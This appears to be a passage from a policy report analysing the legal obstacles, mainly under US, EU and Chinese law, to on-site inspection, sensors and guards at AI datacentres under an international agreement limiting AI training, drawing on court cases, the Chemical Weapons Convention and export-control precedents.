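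The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. In New York v. Burger (1987), it upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars and set three conditions:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must tell owners to expect inspections, and must limit their time, place and scope.

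An AI licensing law could probably meet the second condition, since a host can unplug a transmitter in seconds. It would be harder to show that datacentres are a closely regulated industry. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court declined to treat hotels as one, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It also said that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public. Congress could argue that the largest AI datacentres do pose such a risk, but it would be unwise to make an agreement depend on courts accepting that argument.

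Warrants suit visits better than permanent monitoring. If every company refused entry, monthly inspections of 100 sites would take 1,200 warrants a year. Making consent a condition of an operating licence would be simpler. The rules for nuclear power plants already work this way. Operators must give the government's resident inspectors office space on site and the same immediate access as regular employees.

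Installing permanent equipment may also entitle a datacentre's owner to compensation. In Loretto v. Teleprompter (1982), the Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her allow a small cable television installation on her building. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), it reached the same conclusion about a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for three hours a day on 120 days a year. A law that forced enclosures and guard posts on existing datacentres could therefore lead to compensation claims. The Court treated access that the government requires in return for a licence or other benefit differently, which is another reason to use licensing.

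### Buildings with several tenants

Many datacentre owners rent out space, so the company that controls the building may not control the racks. The US Supreme Court held in Stoner v. California (1964) that a hotel clerk couldn't consent to a police search of a guest's room. By the same reasoning, a datacentre's owner could probably let inspectors into the corridors and plant rooms but not into a customer's locked cage. Inspectors would need the customer's consent or a warrant that covers the cage.

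Customers who rent computing time from a cloud company have no cage of their own, so they have a weaker claim to keep inspectors out of the room. But the US Stored Communications Act restricts when the company can hand over the contents of their files and messages, so inspectors who are allowed to photograph a server still can't demand a copy of its memory.

Building owners could put inspection rights into new leases now, but existing leases may run for ten years or more, and tenants have little reason to renegotiate them. A licensing law could instead apply to whoever operates the accelerators and require building owners to cooperate. Where several tenants share a hall, the verifier would also have to keep its cameras and radio sensors from collecting data about companies outside the agreement, or get those companies' permission.

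### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for international inspections of private companies. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary chemical plants, and the notice they must give depends on the type of inspection.

| Inspection | Minimum notice | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
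| Plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which pose a significant risk | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
| Plants handling Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection of any suspected site | 12 hours before arrival in the country | 84 hours |

In a challenge inspection, inspectors can wait up to five days to enter a site. They give 12 hours' notice before they reach the country, and the host then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. In the meantime, they can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. These rules might be enough for large tanks of chemicals but not for accelerators, so an AI agreement would need shorter delays and a right to search people.

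No state has used the right to a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that sensor readings trigger inspections automatically, but even then American inspectors might need a judge's approval.

When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the government to get a warrant whenever a company refused an inspection. An administrative warrant like the one in the Barlow's case is enough for a routine inspection. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence at a particular place. That may be difficult if the accusing country learned of the site from spies and is unwilling to explain how.

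An alarm from a sensor that both sides had tested would be easier to present to a judge. But most alarms are likely to be false, so the judge might want evidence that several independent sensors detected the same event.

### Protecting trade secrets during an inspection

The convention gives hosts a right to "managed access", which means limiting what inspectors see while still helping them resolve their concern. Hosts can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings of the inspectors' choice. Hosts can also cover computers and log them off. These measures hide information that has little to do with the inspection of a chemical plant, but in a datacentre they would hide what the inspectors came to check. Negotiators would therefore have to write new rules.

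Those rules could treat the outside of a machine differently from its contents. Inspectors might have an absolute right to count accelerators, follow cables and examine seals, while the host could blank its screens and stop anyone from copying memory. If an inspection had to go further, both sides could examine the data in the sealed-off checking facility.

Companies also want a remedy if secrets leak. The 1998 US law that carries out the convention exempts their confidential information from public records requests. It also lets them sue the US government for damage that international inspectors cause, including by revealing trade secrets, which matters because the inspectors themselves are immune from most lawsuits. But if inspectors leaked the weights of a leading AI model, the company's loss could be enormous, and compensation could not make the weights secret again.

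Congress added exceptions that weaken the convention. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and inspectors can't send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. If an AI agreement had the same exceptions, a host could refuse access to any datacentre that worked for its armed forces, and the verifier couldn't take hardware home for teardown. The two sides could instead examine hardware at a jointly run facility in the host's country, but the host could still refuse access to datacentres, which would leave a large gap in verification.

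### Guards, weapons and immunity

A foreign guard who stops a technician at a door could face a lawsuit or arrest unless the agreement protects the guard. OPCW inspectors have much the same personal protection as diplomats. The host country can't arrest them or search their papers, although the OPCW's director-general can lift their immunity from prosecution. The host can reject inspectors in advance.

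This immunity makes spying less risky for an inspector. A host that caught an inspector copying files could expel them and protest, but might be unable to prosecute. The host would therefore want to search inspectors' bags and equipment when they leave, and the agreement would have to allow this expressly.

Ordinary security guards don't have diplomatic protection, and licensing rules make it harder to use foreign ones. American states license private guards under their own rules. In Britain, guards who work for a contractor need a licence from the Security Industry Authority. In China, regulations that took effect in 2010 allow only Chinese citizens to apply for a security guard's certificate. American guards at a Chinese datacentre would therefore need a different legal status, such as that of treaty inspectors.

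Armed foreign guards would face even more obstacles. US federal law bans most foreigners on temporary visas from possessing firearms, with exceptions that include accredited representatives of foreign governments. British guards are normally unarmed. It seems more practical to leave weapons to the host's police and give the verifier's guards a right to observe, raise an alarm and record any refusal. They don't need to be able to stop the host by force, because a host that forces its way past them has already shown that it isn't complying.

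US law also makes it a crime to act in the country for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Diplomats and officially acknowledged representatives are exempt. Chinese inspectors would need to be officially acknowledged before they started work, and private contractors guarding a site for China might need to be too.

Searching staff at the exits would create a dispute about pay. In Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk (2014), the Supreme Court held that federal law didn't require an employer to pay warehouse workers for time spent in security checks after their shifts. California's highest court reached the opposite result under state law in a 2020 case about bag searches at Apple's shops. If 430 people each spent ten minutes a day in searches, the total would be about 72 hours of staff time a day.

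### Filming and recording staff

American law generally allows an employer to film work areas openly, though not toilets or changing rooms. A unionised employer may have to negotiate over new cameras. Recording sound is more restricted because it can capture private conversations. The sound sensors around a pod should therefore ignore audible frequencies, or at least process the signal on the spot and discard speech.

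Face recognition also carries legal risk in Illinois, where a company that collects face or fingerprint data without written consent can owe $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. A badge and a guard's visual check may be legally safer at some sites than an automatic face scanner.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for filming identifiable people. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when they might lose their jobs for refusing, so the basis would probably have to be a legal duty set out in national or EU law. A company that films its staff systematically must usually assess the effect on their privacy first. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a right to decide jointly with the employer on equipment that can monitor staff. Its objections could therefore delay the installation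 of cameras even after two governments had agreed on them.

The GDPR and China's Personal Information Protection Law set further conditions on sending footage to another country. Keeping the video in the building would avoid most of these conditions and also protect the host's secrets. Software could blur faces unless there is an incident. The agreement should also bar employers from using the footage to discipline staff for lateness or long breaks. Technicians who trust that rule may be less likely to cover or avoid cameras.

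### What AI, cybersecurity and chip laws already allow

AI-specific laws give officials little physical access to datacentres. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither creates a general right to enter a datacentre.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it through software interfaces or source code, which doesn't require a visit to the building. For AI systems that the Act regulates as products, national authorities can also use the EU's market surveillance rules, which allow unannounced inspections of business premises. Officials could use these powers to investigate whether a product complies, but not to keep guards and sensors at a datacentre in case it is training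 a model.

Cybersecurity laws give governments more power to enter datacentres. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers companies that provide datacentre services, and lets authorities carry out on-site inspections and random checks of the most important companies. In China, police rules that took effect in 2018 let officers enter the machine rooms of internet companies, including datacentre providers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to help with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. EU and Chinese authorities can therefore enter many of the datacentres in their own territory, but they can't use these laws to admit a rival's inspectors.

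Chip export rules come closest to international inspection. US officials visit foreign buyers to check that controlled goods are where the exporter said they would be. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges these visits there. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, a policy adopted in October 2022 lets the US Commerce Department put the buyer on a list that restricts its imports. After another 60 days, the department can move the buyer to a much stricter list.

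Under a rule from October 2024, foreign datacentres can also apply for a status that lets them import AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants must accept on-site reviews by US officials. These arrangements show that companies and governments will sometimes accept foreign inspectors in return for chips. But the visits check where the hardware is and who uses it, not every computation it performs, and 60 days is long enough to finish a sizeable training run.

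### What draft agreements would require

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Countries would locate their existing chips and gather them in monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would look for undeclared chips using supply-chain records, company reports, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and the draft supports independent checks by both countries.

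Implementing this would require extensive domestic legislation. American police would normally need a criminal warrant to search a warehouse for undeclared chips, and Congress would first have to make hiding them a crime. Moving a company's accelerators to a monitored site would probably lead to claims for compensation. The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry.

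Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with continuous monitoring as the main method and on-site inspections as a backup. They expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. This suggests putting rights of entry and immunity in the treaty itself, and the details of sensors and seals in a technical annex that the parties can change quickly. Otherwise, the US Senate might have to vote again whenever engineers improved the equipment. Domestic law would also need to allow updated equipment, within limits that legislators had set beforehand.

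Past treaties also protected monitoring from outside. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that banned interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven that banned concealment. All were in treaties between two states. An AI agreement could copy these clauses, but it would have to exempt the metal enclosures and jammers around pods, which are meant to hide radio signals. Both sides might then want the right to inspect anything the shielding hides.

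A shutdown would need much less new law, because nobody would have to jam radios or tap users' messages, and cameras would film few workers. Governments would still need power to order the machines off, keep the breakers locked and let inspectors in. American owners could demand compensation for lost income, but they might not get it. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking of property. An open-ended shutdown of hardware that loses much of its value in two or three years would give owners a stronger case.

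### American and Chinese objections to foreign inspectors

American governments have often wanted other countries inspected more closely than the United States. In July 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the inspections would endanger national security and companies' confidential information without reliably detecting violations. AI companies could make the same argument, and they would have more at stake because one stolen file can contain an entire model.

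China has raised similar objections to devices that could report on its computers. On 31 July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would probably be even more suspicious of a sensor that an American agency had installed.

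But China has sometimes given way. For more than a decade it kept American regulators from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In December 2020 the United States passed a law to remove those companies from its stock markets if inspections remained blocked. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks examining records in Hong Kong. The US regulator said it had complete access for the first time. China could send accounting records to Hong Kong, whereas datacentre inspectors would have to work inside the sites. China also gave way under a threat to its companies' access to American investors, and an AI agreement would need to make the consequences of refusal just as serious for both sides.
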